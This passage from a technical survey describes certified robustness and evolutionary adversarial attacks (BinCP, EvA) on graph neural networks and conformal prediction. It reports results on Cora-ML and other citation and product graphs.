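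The noise on graphs has to suit binary features. For Cora-ML, both studies deleted each word with probability 60% and added each absent word with probability 1%. A noisy copy of the average paper keeps about 20 of its 50 words and gains about 28 others, so most of the words in the GCN's input are false.

In exchange, the sets protect against very small changes. BinCP required a share of 90% on Cora-ML. The table shows how far this requirement must fall for different attacks, calculated with the method's formula for exact probabilities.

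| Changes the sets protect against | Required share of noisy copies |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One deleted word | 84% |
| Three deleted words | 55% |
| One added word | 55% |
| One added and three deleted words | 35% |

Protecting against one added word lowers the requirement as much as protecting against three deletions, because the random noise can easily delete a word but rarely adds a given one.

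Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also warn that their transductive Cora-ML test is unrealistic, because the defender has the clean graph during training and could achieve perfect robustness by memorising it. They present the results only as a comparison between the two methods. In an inductive test, recomputing the calibration scores would not be safe, because the attacked test nodes would change those scores through message passing. They leave this problem open.

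### EvA, an evolutionary attack on links

Most attacks on links follow the gradient of a loss, which requires a smooth objective. Coverage is not smooth, because a node's prediction set either contains its true class or does not. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a search that needs only the model's outputs.

Each candidate attack is a list of links to add or delete. The search starts with 1,024 candidates, which are random except that every change involves at least one attacked node. In each of 500 rounds, it scores the candidates by the accuracy that remains after the attack, combines parts of the best lists into new ones, and randomly replaces about 1% of the entries. The replacements avoid nodes that the model already misclassifies, since further changes there would waste the budget.

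The choice of objective mattered most. With a budget of 10% of the links at the attacked nodes, a simple evolutionary search that maximised the usual training loss left a GCN on Cora-ML with 77% accuracy. Using accuracy as the objective lowered this to 48%, and adding the targeted replacements lowered it further to 42%.

The next table compares EvA with PRBCD, the strongest gradient-based attack in the study. The tests are inductive, and the GCN had 81% accuracy on Cora-ML before the attack.

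| Graph and budget | Accuracy under PRBCD | Accuracy under EvA |
|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, 2% | 73.2 | 69.0 |
| Cora-ML, 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 |
| Cora-ML, 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 |
| Cora-ML, 20% | 47.2 | 35.4 |
| CiteSeer, 10% | 74.3 | 58.3 |
| PubMed, 10% | 55.5 | 42.9 |

Training the GCN on graphs attacked by PRBCD raised its accuracy under EvA only from 42% to 49% at the 10% budget on Cora-ML.

EvA's advantage was smaller in some other settings. On Amazon Computers with a 10% budget, accuracy was 60% under EvA and 62% under PRBCD. In a transductive test on Cora-ML with budgets of 15% and 20%, the GCN's accuracies under EvA, PRBCD and a third attack were within about 2 points of one another. On ogbn-arxiv with a 1% budget, EvA was slightly weaker than PRBCD until Akhondzadeh and colleagues split the attacked nodes into groups and ran the search on each group in turn, which lowered accuracy from 67%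 to 61%. EvA also runs the model on every candidate at every step, which an attacker with limited access could not do.

### Attacking the coverage

Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked conformal prediction by changing the search objective from accuracy to coverage and leaving the rest of the search unchanged. The defender calibrates on a random subset of the unlabelled nodes. The attacker cannot know this subset, so it computes a threshold from all the unlabelled nodes. This threshold should be close to the defender's.

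A misclassified node can still have its true class in its prediction set. In the example with a threshold of 0.70, a reinforcement-learning paper with probabilities of 55% for neural networks and 35% for reinforcement learning is misclassified, but its set contains both classes. To remove the true class, the attacker has to push its probability below 30%. The attack must also raise scores more at the attacked nodes than at the calibration nodes, because an equal rise would raise the threshold too and restore the coverage.

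On Cora-ML, coverage fell quickly as the attack budget grew. It fell more slowly for a GCN trained on attacked graphs, but that model was also vulnerable. When the same search was run to increase set size, it made the sets larger and thus less useful. Recalibrating on the current graph protects coverage when a graph grows naturally, but not here, because the attack makes the test nodes differ from the calibration nodes.

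Smoothing over links could in principle give a guarantee against such attacks, but EvA can also target models that use it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked a smoothed GNN whose noise deleted each link with probability 40% and added each absent link with probability 0.1%. A paper in Cora-ML has 5.7 links on average, so a noisy copy keeps about 3.4 of them and gains about 2.8 false ones. The attack reduced the number of nodes with a guaranteed label but left the smoothed model's accuracy unchanged, so a defender who checked only accuracy on labelled nodes would not have noticed it. With a 5% budget, the share of nodes with a correct and guaranteed label fell below the accuracy of a network that ignores the links.
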